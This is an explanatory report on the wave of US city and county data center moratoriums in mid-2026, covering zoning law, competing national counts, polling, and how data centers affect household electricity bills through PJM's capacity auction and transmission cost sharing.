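# The US local data center moratoriums of July 2026

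## Data centers and the local power to stop them

In July 2026, city and county councils across the United States voted to stop approving new data centers, the buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence (AI), for between a few months and two years. On July 7 the council of Prince George's County, Maryland, just outside Washington, adopted a two-year pause. One member voted no because of the length and others abstained, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. On July 27 the city council of Hillsboro, Oregon, unanimously adopted a 120-day pause, the first in that state (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). A day later Montgomery County, Maryland, voted unanimously for an 18-month pause. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 5 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause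 construction, and that most of the officials involved wanted time to write development standards rather than a permanent ban.

### What a data center is, and what a megawatt means

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a US Congressional Research Service report, defines a data center as a facility that houses servers, storage devices and network equipment for handling large amounts of data. About half of a data center's electricity goes to the computing equipment. Cooling typically takes another 40%, because the equipment turns the power it uses into heat.

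The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the term "data center" to everything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility. Hyperscale means very large, but it has no fixed minimum size. Lawson and colleagues give a minimum of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, but some of these sites cover a million square feet or more. Lawmakers set their own thresholds. The Banner reported that Montgomery County's pause covers sites with a monthly demand of at least 25 megawatts. The moratorium in Mattoon, a small city in Illinois, starts at 21,780 square feet, about half an acre, according to the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

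AI is the main reason new data centers are so big. Developers first train an AI model by running enormous datasets through it until it performs well, then use it to answer people's requests, which is called inference. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it works better when the chips are on one site. It also keeps the chips busy. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training servers work at 80% of their maximum, compared with 20% for inference servers in 2030. It estimates that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and projects that they will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%.

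That forecast is uncertain. The same team's range for 2030 runs from 9.5% to 15.3%, and Lawson and colleagues cite a study, prepared for an environmental group, that found such projections tend to be too high. Smith and colleagues also leave out any large change in regulation or grid power supply, so their numbers don't include the effects of a wave of local pauses.

Megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, are the usual measure of how much electricity a single site can draw at one moment. The average US home used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. That is an average draw of about 1.18 kilowatts. A data center drawing a constant 50 MW therefore uses as much electricity as about 42,000 average homes, one drawing 100 MW as much as about 85,000, and one drawing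 800 MW as much as about 677,000.

Homes in Massachusetts use much less electricity than homes in Georgia, so 100 MW matches the use of roughly 128,000 homes in Massachusetts and 68,000 in Georgia. Developers often announce the most power a site might ever request from the grid, plus a safety margin, and actual use is lower. Still, even modest projects are large for a town. The developer of a site in Holyoke, Massachusetts, described its plan to NEPM as "a small 20 megawatt re-use of a vacant mill" (*Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium*, 2026). At full power, it would have used as much electricity as about 26,000 Massachusetts homes.

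### Who controls what

Much of the anger at data centers is about electricity bills, which local governments mostly do not control. A household's rate covers generating the power, moving it long distances on high-voltage lines (transmission), delivering it on local lines (distribution), and whatever else the regulator allows. In the early 1900s, the states gave electric utilities local monopolies and in return required them to get their rates approved. State regulators, or in some places local ones, still oversee distribution and the final retail rate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, and utilities generally pass the transmission rates it sets straight through to customers. Most of Texas is an exception, because its grid does not exchange power with neighboring states.

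Regional grid operators work under FERC's rules. The largest, PJM, manages transmission for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It also runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years. A new data center in one PJM state can therefore affect costs in another. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the Prince George's council and sponsored its pause, told Inside Climate News that "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in" (*Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*). Oriadha says county residents already pay more because of data centers across the river in Virginia.

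Cities and counties decide what people may build on a piece of land, how close it may be to houses, and how loud it may be. Because a data center needs a site, local officials can use these powers to stop a project even when their real worry is a cost that someone else regulates. David Lapp, who represents residential utility customers in Maryland, defends the county pauses because they give state and federal regulators more time to finish their rules. The state's utility commission is still drafting its data center rules, and FERC has ordered grid operators to propose reforms. Lapp's argument is reasonable, but it depends on regulators finishing the rules before the pauses end, which the counties don't control.

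Local officials have other tools, and *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects those recommended in 17 public guides. One is the community benefit agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on harm. Another is a letter in which the utility confirms that it has enough capacity. A third is the large-load tariff, a separate electricity rate and contract for very large customers, meant to make them pay for the equipment built for them. To get such a tariff, a council usually has to persuade the state regulator, unless the city owns its utility.

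### The legal terms

Zoning is the local law that sets which land uses are allowed where, and on what conditions. It can also ban a use entirely. In a July update, Montgomery County (2026) described a plan to add a "hyperscale data center" use to its code and prohibit it in every zone.

When a code allows a use by right, officials must approve any project that meets the written standards, without a vote by residents or elected officials. Prince William County, Virginia, has a special district where data centers are allowed by right. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a briefing on the Washington region by the law firm Venable, describes a proposal to end by-right approval there. A special use, called a conditional use in some codes, needs a case-by-case decision, normally after a public hearing. Boards of zoning appeals commonly hear such requests, and in July Worcester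 County (2026), on Maryland's coast, paused all such board proceedings on data centers.

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for a kind of development. Charlotte's began on June 8, 2026, and was set to last 150 days. A ban has no end date and prohibits the development throughout the jurisdiction. Holyoke's council voted for a ban on June 16.

In practice, bans and moratoriums can be more alike than they sound. Holyoke councilor Meg Magrath-Smith told WAMC, in *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026), that the idea was to pass the ban first, do the research, and then perhaps write an ordinance that allows some centers. Moratoriums can also be extended. Hillsboro's council may add six months to its original 120 days, and the two-year pause in Prince George's County extended steps the council took in 2025.

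Almost every pause exempts some projects, through either a grandfathering clause or vested rights. A council can choose to include a grandfathering clause, which exempts existing or already approved projects. Anne Arundel County, Maryland, exempted the expansion of existing data centers from its 15-month pause in September, as Gellman (2026) reported in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*. Vested rights protect a developer who already has a permit, or has spent substantially on the project, against a later change in the rules. These rights come from state law, so a council cannot remove them. Charlotte tells residents that construction may continue during the pause, because state law exempts projects that had approval or a complete application before June 8.

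A local government also needs the legal power to declare a pause. Maryland's counties have home rule, which gives them broad power to act unless state law forbids it. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state has given it. On July 22, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted 6-1 to have staff study a pause. The county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the board that Virginia law permits moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis. Yet Venable reports that Front Royal and Warren County, under the same state law, adopted a moratorium in June.

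Preemption occurs when state or federal law overrides local law. For instance, a county could not set its own price for interstate electricity transmission, because the Federal Power Act gives that job to FERC. Similarly, if a state legislature ordered counties to accept data centers in industrial zones, the state law would override a county ban covering those zones.

A city also usually can't block a data center outside its limits, because the county governs unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city or town. A developer turned away by a city can therefore often look at a site just past the city line. Some states let cities zone land beyond their limits. Mattoon has zoning authority up to 1.5 miles out, and its moratorium applies there too.

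A moratorium may need approval from more than one body within the same local government. In Indianapolis, a council committee backed a pause by 10-3 on July 13, but the measure still had to pass the full council and then a separate development commission, according to WFYI's *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis* (2026). Cassel's *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (2026) reports that the commission approved the pause on August 19 and that it runs through 2027. In Montgomery County, the elected executive ordered a six-month pause in June without the council, and a developer, Atmosphere Data Centers, appealed, arguing that the order exceeded the executive's authority. The council's own 18-month version went through public hearings and a vote, which probably makes it harder to challenge.

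### The usual order of approvals

A large project needs several local approvals. The names differ from place to place, and some codes merge or skip a step, but the order is roughly this:

1. Zoning. If the code allows a data center on the site by right, the developer can move on. Otherwise the developer needs a rezoning (a vote to change the rules for that land), a special use approval, or a variance, which excuses one site from a particular rule.
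2. Subdivision plan. A developer who wants to divide the land into new lots submits a preliminary plan showing the lots, roads and utility lines.
3. Site plan. Officials review the layout: where the buildings, generators and electrical substation go, how far they stand from the neighbors, and what screens them from view.
4. Permits. A grading permit allows the builder to move earth, and a building permit allows construction. Staff issue both against written standards, normally without a hearing.

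The developer also has to find electricity, usually by asking the local utility for a connection, and that request proceeds on a separate schedule. Lawson and colleagues note that new power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than the data center. A project waiting for power may therefore lose little from a pause of a few months.

Which projects a pause affects depends a good deal on the step it blocks. The City of Hillsboro will not accept new land use applications for data centers or battery energy storage systems (BESS), but anyone who applied before July 27 may continue (*Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities*, 2026). Prince George's County Council (2026) chose later steps. Its resolution stops the processing and approval of preliminary subdivision plans that include data centers, as well as the issuing of grading and building permits,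 so it can block a developer whose land already has the right zoning.

Rogers, the Loudoun County attorney, warned that a pause there probably could not cover applications that staff approve without a board vote. By-right projects tend to be approved this way, so the pause could miss the data centers that residents never had a hearing on.

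## How many places acted, and when

Several Georgia counties were among the first places to pause data centers. According to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), Douglas and Coweta counties had already acted by July 2025, when DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, adopted a 100-day moratorium over a proposed campus of about 95 acres. A few scattered places had acted earlier. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts restrictions from 2023 onward, though most date from 2026.

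Bommarito's inventory, the clearest record of the early growth, lists at least 222 moratoriums in 30 states as of April 2026, which Bommarito identified from about 4,400 documents. Of the 213 with a recorded date, 24 came before 2025, 59 in 2025 (about five a month), and 130 in the first four months of 2026 (more than 30 a month). Most of the moratoriums target data centers, but the total also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage.

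The pace picked up again in the summer. Over 150 local governments adopted a temporary or permanent ban in July, many at emergency meetings, according to The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* (2026). The technology news site's tracker listed more than 300 bans when it launched in late June and more than 500 by the start of August.

Some of that growth could come from better searching, which also turns up older bans that a tracker had missed. But the phrase "data center moratorium" also came up more often in public meetings. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and sells the results to developers, searched meeting records for it. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that mentions were nearly nonexistent in mid-2025, passed 100 a month in early 2026 and topped 800 a month by the summer. They were still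 rising in August, so July may not have been the peak.

Councils acted quickly partly because they copy each other. In 88 of the 1,030 places where GatherGov found discussion of a moratorium, the meeting record includes a direct reference to another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. The council of El Monte, California, used a 45-day ordinance from neighboring Montebello as a template. Residents of Clinton, Iowa, cited Denver's one-year pause. Copying saves a council most of the drafting and gives residents an easy argument at a public hearing. Within months, Florida went from almost no discussion to 37 places with a formal process, many of them in adjacent counties. Aton adds that opponents have a better chance of steering a local process than a state one.

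Some towns adopted moratoriums in response to a local proposal rather than copying other places. More than 350 residents of Lysander, a town near Syracuse, came to a meeting on May 7, 2026, to oppose a proposed 300 MW data center, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research group in New York State. The town board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium.

### Why the counts differ

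National counts published within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2026 ranged from 54 to more than 530. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local data center moratoriums in a July 29 report, according to S&P Global (2026). Earlier in the year, Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, had recorded just over 60 places with a moratorium or restrictive ordinance. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reported that Heatmap's count was above 530 local laws in 42 states by August 10.

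Much of the gap is probably due to how thoroughly each group searched. No government agency keeps a list, and many of the places involved are small. The Information reviewed thousands of legal documents and local news reports. The National League of Cities, which represents city governments, found only 76 local governments that had even attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, and Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* describes the list as far from exhaustive. The list includes three permanent bans but omits the one in San Marcos, Texas.

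The counts also differ in what they include. Heatmap counts restrictive laws, which can include zoning rules that make data centers harder to build without stopping them. The Information counts active bans, so a 120-day pause from July drops out by late November unless the council extends it. The League's 76 includes a small number of failed attempts. Some totals also combine levels of government. Brown's *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers* reports more than 100 proposed moratoriums across the local, county, state and national levels.

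The largest count comes from GatherGov, which reports that 632 jurisdictions "hit pause" between January and early September. Only 270 of them had adopted a moratorium, and another 25 had extended one. The rest, more than half, had no pause in force and had only formally introduced an ordinance or told staff to study one. GatherGov says a staff study leads to adoption more often than not. The categories add up to 647, so some places probably appear in two. Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet sorted the discussions into stages, and Adhikari gives no error rate for it.

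GatherGov counted 295 adoptions and extensions, well below The Information's 500, even though its count runs a month later. This may be because GatherGov covers only activity since January 2026 and mainly follows cities and counties, while in Michigan, for example, townships also adopt moratoriums. Bommarito found 34 Michigan communities with data center moratoriums by April. GatherGov's September figure for the state is at most 33, including places that were only studying a pause.

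The counts for Georgia are more consistent. Bommarito counted at least 24 local governments with data center pauses in April, a Georgia Tech research center later counted almost 40 that had approved one, and GatherGov counted 45 in a formal process in September, the most of any state.

Some sources also repeat old figures. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a law firm's September paper, reports "more than 100" local governments with bans or restrictions, a fifth of the number The Information had found a month earlier. The paper links those measures to $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, but Bommarito dates that estimate to early 2025, before most of the measures existed.

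The newest national counts are from October. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, October 7, 2026) covers towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or a ban. Ten days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a study that checked more than 300 local moratoriums against individual planned projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Each count comes from a different list, so neither is good evidence that the total fell after August.

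| Count | As of (2026) | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | At least 222 | Adopted moratoriums, including those on solar, wind and battery storage |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, in S&P Global | July 29 | 54 | Local data center moratoriums |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | Mid-2026 | At least 76 | Attempted moratoriums and bans, most of them adopted |
| Georgia Tech, in Route Fifty | Mid-2026 | Almost 40 | Approved moratoriums, Georgia only |
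| The Information | Start of August | More than 500 | Active temporary and permanent bans |
| Heatmap, in Stan | August 10 | More than 530 | Restrictive local laws of any kind |
| GatherGov, in Adhikari | September 10 | 632 | Studies, proposals, adoptions and extensions since January; 295 are adoptions or extensions |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Places that have passed a moratorium or ban |
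| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | October 17 | More than 300 | Local moratoriums checked against planned projects |

The best estimate is that about 500 places had a pause or ban in force in late summer 2026. The Information and Heatmap separately reached similar totals, although Heatmap's definition is broader.

Heatmap's and The Information's counts agree less well about July. Heatmap found nearly 190 new laws between June 1 and about August 10. If more than 150 of those passed in July, fewer than 40 passed in June and early August combined. Either July had several times as many new laws as June, or The Information's list includes many July votes that Heatmap's does not.

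### July 2026

Not all of July's votes put a pause in force. Some moved one forward, or only asked staff to look into it.

| Date | Place | Action | Status at the end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 7 | Prince George's County, Maryland | Council approved a two-year pause | Adopted |
| July 13 | Indianapolis, Indiana | Council committee backed a pause, 10-3 | Advanced |
| July 22 | Loudoun County, Virginia | Board told staff to study a pause, 6-1 | Proposed |
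| July 27 | Hillsboro, Oregon | Council approved a 120-day pause | Adopted |
| July 28 | Montgomery County, Maryland | Council approved an 18-month pause for projects of 25 MW or more without building permits | Adopted |
| July | Worcester County, Maryland | County paused zoning appeals proceedings on data centers | Adopted |

Two actions from that summer are easy to misdate to July. San Marcos banned data centers in every zoning district by a 4-3 vote on June 16, but Adhikari gives only the month, and the Texas Tribune article cited for the vote is dated June 30. The Indianapolis pause was still before the council in July and became final on August 19.

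On July 14, New York became the first state to act when its governor ordered a one-year freeze on environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more.

On July 18, data center opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Humans First, a conservative group that wants stricter rules on AI, organized the protests. It had announced the day a month earlier as a protest against the "unchecked expansion of AI data centers", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026).

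The protests were widespread, but their size is unclear. The group's spokesman had no national or city crowd counts to give Reuters that day, and local organizers said turnout was lower than expected in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Humans First, told Reuters that the anger was nonpartisan and compared it to the early Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. Not all the protesters were asking for moratoriums, and Kremer and some other organizers said they do not support them, according to Reuters' *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*. The protests are therefore better evidence of how far opposition to data centers had spread than of support for moratoriums.

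### What the polls asked

The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9, just after the protests, and found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable with a new data center opening in their area (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*). That included 68% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican.

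Pew also found that 54% of respondents thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, half thought so for household energy costs, and 49% for the quality of life of people nearby. More people were uncomfortable with a local data center than gave a negative answer on any one of these effects, so some of the discomfort may have other causes, or come from people who worry about only one effect.

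Other polls have higher numbers. Stan cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Adhikari cites Ipsos polling in which opposition to a nearby data center rose from about half of Americans in late 2025 to roughly 70% within months. Pew's 60% doesn't show a later decline, because Pew asked about comfort and the others asked about opposition. None of these questions was about whether a local government should impose a moratorium, and a person can dislike having a data center nearby but still prefer strict conditions to a halt.

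### August to November

Local governments continued to act after July. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026). Like GatherGov's total, that figure includes both proposals and adopted measures.

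*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found in September that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, even though more of the new facilities were going to rural areas. Many places can therefore still be open to developers even when the national count of bans is high.

Some councils were closely divided. In Memphis, Tennessee, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6-6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7-5 on October 20 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). GatherGov had found nine places that rejected a moratorium outright in 2026, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Little Rock, Arkansas.

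Voters were more one-sided. In June, residents of Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent citywide ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, the first such ban in the country to pass by public vote. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, of at least 50 local measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, the day after the midterm elections, and in 46 they chose tighter control, either by approving restrictions or by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged development. Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where data centers are already disputed, so these places are not a representative sample of the country.

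On November 9 the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. The next day Boise, Idaho, adopted an immediate moratorium on what its mayor, Lauren McLean, calls "mega data centers". The city had no applications to build one.

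## How data centers affect household electricity bills

In the territory of PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, the evidence mostly supports the claim that data centers have raised electricity bills. In other places and earlier years, growing demand seems to have held rates down. The effect depends largely on whether the grid has enough capacity for a new customer, and on who pays when it doesn't.

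### The four parts of a bill

Most of a household's bill pays for energy (the electricity itself), capacity (keeping power plants available for the hours of highest demand), transmission, and distribution.

A grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first, and in each hour the most expensive plant it needs sets the wholesale price of electricity. When a data center runs day and night, more expensive plants run more often, which raises the price for everyone until someone builds cheaper supply. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. Wholesale costs also move with the price of natural gas, so data centers are not the only reason for the increase.

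Distribution is probably the part of the bill that data centers affect least, because the largest ones usually connect straight to high-voltage lines and hardly use the local network. Distribution charges can still rise for other reasons. In April 2026, Ohio's regulator let AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, raise its distribution revenue by $11 million, compared with the $97 million it had requested, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). AEP Ohio will also set a minimum monthly charge for new data centers.

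A large new customer can also lower other customers' bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility's lines cost $100 million a year and its customers use 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so they pay $10 per MWh for the lines. A data center then adds 2 million MWh. If the existing lines can serve it, the same $100 million comes to $8.33 per MWh, and everyone else pays less. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new lines, and all customers share that cost, they pay $11.67 per MWh. Other customers pay no more than before as long as the data center adds no more than $20 million a year in costs, or pays the excess itself.

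Capacity and transmission are where most of the dispute in PJM lies, because the region shares both costs across state lines.

### PJM's capacity auction

PJM buys capacity for a "delivery year" that starts on June 1. To decide how many megawatts to buy, it forecasts the year's peak demand and adds a reserve. Power plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, as do customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every seller it accepts gets the same "clearing price", stated in dollars per megawatt per day. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on to those customers.

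Because everyone pays the clearing price, a small increase in demand can raise the total cost a lot. Suppose a grid needs 100 MW and can get it at $50 per MW-day, for $5,000 a day. If it needs 105 MW, and the last 5 MW are available only at $250 per MW-day, all 105 MW are paid for at that price. The total is then $26,250 a day, so a 5% increase in demand has raised the cost by 425%.

PJM's prices have jumped in this way. The first three columns below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows what each price would cost a home that draws 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks.

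| Delivery year | Clearing price per MW-day | Total (capacity bought × price) | Yearly cost for a home drawing 3 kW at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $356 |

A home's yearly capacity cost is its share of peak demand in megawatts, multiplied by the daily capacity price and by 365. For a home with a share of 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW), the cost before the jump was 0.003 × $28.92 × 365, or about $32 a year. At the 2026/27 price, it is 0.003 × $329.17 × 365, or about $360 a year, an increase of around $27 a month.

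This estimate is rough because PJM also adjusts for reserves and for how reliable each type of plant is, and because not every household pays the auction price. PJM noted when it announced the latest results on July 14 that some suppliers own their plants or have long-term contracts, so the $16.4 billion total differs from the cost to customers (PJM, 2026).

The last three prices would have been higher without a cap, which PJM set up with FERC and the governors of its 13 states. In July 2026 the price hit the cap and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of what its reliability standard requires. PJM says the shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

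### How much of the cost is due to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the July auction's cost to data centers. For the last four auctions combined, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost (46%) to them. Its president, Joseph Bowring, gave both figures to Utility Dive.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) describes this kind of figure as the auction's actual cost minus what it would have cost without data center load in the forecast of peak demand. For July 2026, the cost without that load comes to about $10.1 billion. Including data centers therefore raised the cost by about 62%, and that increase made up 38% of the final cost.

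Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for data centers that had not been built but could open by the 2027/28 delivery year, according to Utility Dive. If they open late or not at all, customers will have paid to reserve power plants for them.

It's hard to know how many proposed data centers will open. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) gathered evidence on this for a May complaint to FERC. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, including about 30 GW from data centers. But developers often ask several utilities about the same project, and each utility makes its own forecast using whatever method it considers reasonable. ComEd, the Chicago area's utility, reported 28 GW of requests from large customers, while its parent company,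 Exelon, submitted half that amount to PJM.

Bowring wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction. They would have to contract for their own power plants, or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers, but Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. The American Public Power Association reported the monitor's view that even if new data centers brought their own generation, the effect of those already on the grid would remain.

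The monitor's figures also leave much of the price increase unexplained. It estimates that the July auction would have cost $10.1 billion even without data centers, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024/25. Part of that gap arose because Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, covered its capacity needs outside the auction for 2024/25 and returned to it for 2025/26. PJM also changed how it measures the reliability of power plants that year.

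Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that the design of PJM's capacity auction is the main reason power bills in the region rose by about 20%. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its version of the model, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

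The two explanations overlap. If PJM's model makes it buy more capacity than it needs, the mistake costs far more when demand is already close to supply, and data centers are a major reason demand is that high. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are reluctant to build power plants because they don't know how many data centers will be built and because PJM may change the market's rules. Uncertainty about data centers can therefore keep prices high even if many of the projects are never built.

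The monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction likely understates how much they would have added without the price cap. The monitor calculated that an uncapped auction would have cost $9.9 billion more. Data centers would probably have accounted for much of that increase.

### Transmission costs that cross state lines

When PJM needs new high-voltage lines, it divides the cost among the zones of its grid. For the biggest lines, it divides half of the cost by each zone's share of peak demand and the other half using a computer model of how much power flows over the line to each zone. For smaller projects, it uses only the model.

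Under these rules, a family in Baltimore helps pay for transmission lines that PJM needs because of data centers in Virginia. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimates that three recent rounds of projects, which cost more than $22 billion in total, will add $1.6 billion to Maryland's bills over ten years, with the increases starting in 2029. The average household would pay $345 over the decade, or just under $3 a month. That is much less than the increase in capacity costs in the example above, but customers keep paying for a transmission line for decades, and more rounds are coming.

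These estimates come from experts the office hired for its case against PJM. PJM's flow model is supposed to assign the cost of a line to the zones that benefit from it, but the office argues that the model fails when almost all of the new demand is in a few places. The office wants FERC to make the zones with the data centers pay.

### Where new demand has lowered rates

However, a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared retail electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. The study's explanation is that utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales, as in the example of the $100 million lines.

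I see no conflict between that result and the monitor's.

The study ends in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. It also measures average prices across all customers. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so adding more of them lowers the average even if no household's rate changes.

New demand is most likely to lower household rates where a utility has spare power plants and lines, and where the new customer pays more than it costs to serve. Both conditions are hard to meet in PJM, which is currently short of capacity and where one forecast sets the price for 13 states. Elsewhere, the first few data centers could use up a region's spare capacity, so that the next ones require new lines and plants.

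### Large-load tariffs and the AEP Ohio case

A large-load tariff is meant to make the new customer cover its costs. AEP Ohio's tariff is a useful example because it followed a pause, though the utility imposed that pause itself.

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio. According to the law firm Vorys, it wanted time to study the effects of an expected 30,000 MW of new demand. The company's Ohio customers had a combined peak of 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years, the radio station WOWO reported. The Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the tariff, criticizes the company in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) for acting without prior approval from the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO).

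During the 28-month pause, two groups proposed competing settlements. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center company and several business groups backed one. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other. PUCO (2025) adopted the second settlement on July 9, 2025, and ordered AEP Ohio to end the pause as soon as possible.

The tariff took effect two weeks later. According to AEP, the utility's parent company, a large new data center must pay for at least 85% of the electricity it signs up for, even if it uses less. The terms last 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. The developer must prove that it can afford them, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels. Vorys adds that developers must repay all construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than a year. It says they must also control a specific site, which makes it harder to request power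 for the same project in several places.

The tariff then cut the 30 GW of inquiries to 13 GW of projects whose developers paid for a formal study. AEP (2025) counted 85% of that, or 11.1 GW, in the forecast it gave PJM in September 2025. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for only 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. That is about half the amount in the forecast, though more developers may sign later.

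AEP Ohio cites this as proof that the tariff works. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, argues that the 30,000 MW figure was always speculative. If the association is right, the tariff drove away fewer real projects than it appears to have. But the utility would also have been planning around demand that was never likely to appear, which a fee for joining the queue can reveal at little cost.

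The tariff leaves several costs uncovered. It exempts new data centers under 25 MW and, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page, those that already had service or a contract, although that second exemption could change. About 12 GW of the nearly 18 GW of data centers AEP Ohio has under contract, or two-thirds, appears to come from agreements that predate the tariff.

A state's tariff also doesn't cover costs charged to other states. As the Maryland Office of People's Counsel explains, a state regulator can only divide up the transmission costs that PJM has assigned to that state. If a data center in Ohio requires a new line and PJM charges part of it to Maryland, Ohio's tariff doesn't reduce Maryland's share. Maryland's customers still pay that share even if the data center never opens.

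The tariff also does not change how PJM sets the capacity price. It can help indirectly by keeping speculative projects out of the demand forecast, but every real data center still adds to the demand that sets the price for everyone.

### What a local pause can do for bills

Krystal Oriadha, the Prince George's council chair, and Lapp both supported the county's two-year pause. Lapp values the time it gives regulators, while Oriadha told Inside Climate News that a county cannot control some effects of data centers and that the industry has to be "regulated on the national level".

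Oriadha is right about the direct effect. PJM wanted about 156,000 MW of capacity for 2028/29, so a 100 MW project is less than 0.1% of the total. The auction fell 6,831 MW short and the price was at its cap, so canceling several projects of that size would probably not have changed the price. The developer may also build somewhere else. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group that supports moratoriums, warns in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* that they can push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections. If that area is also in PJM, households in the first county face much the same capacity price as before.

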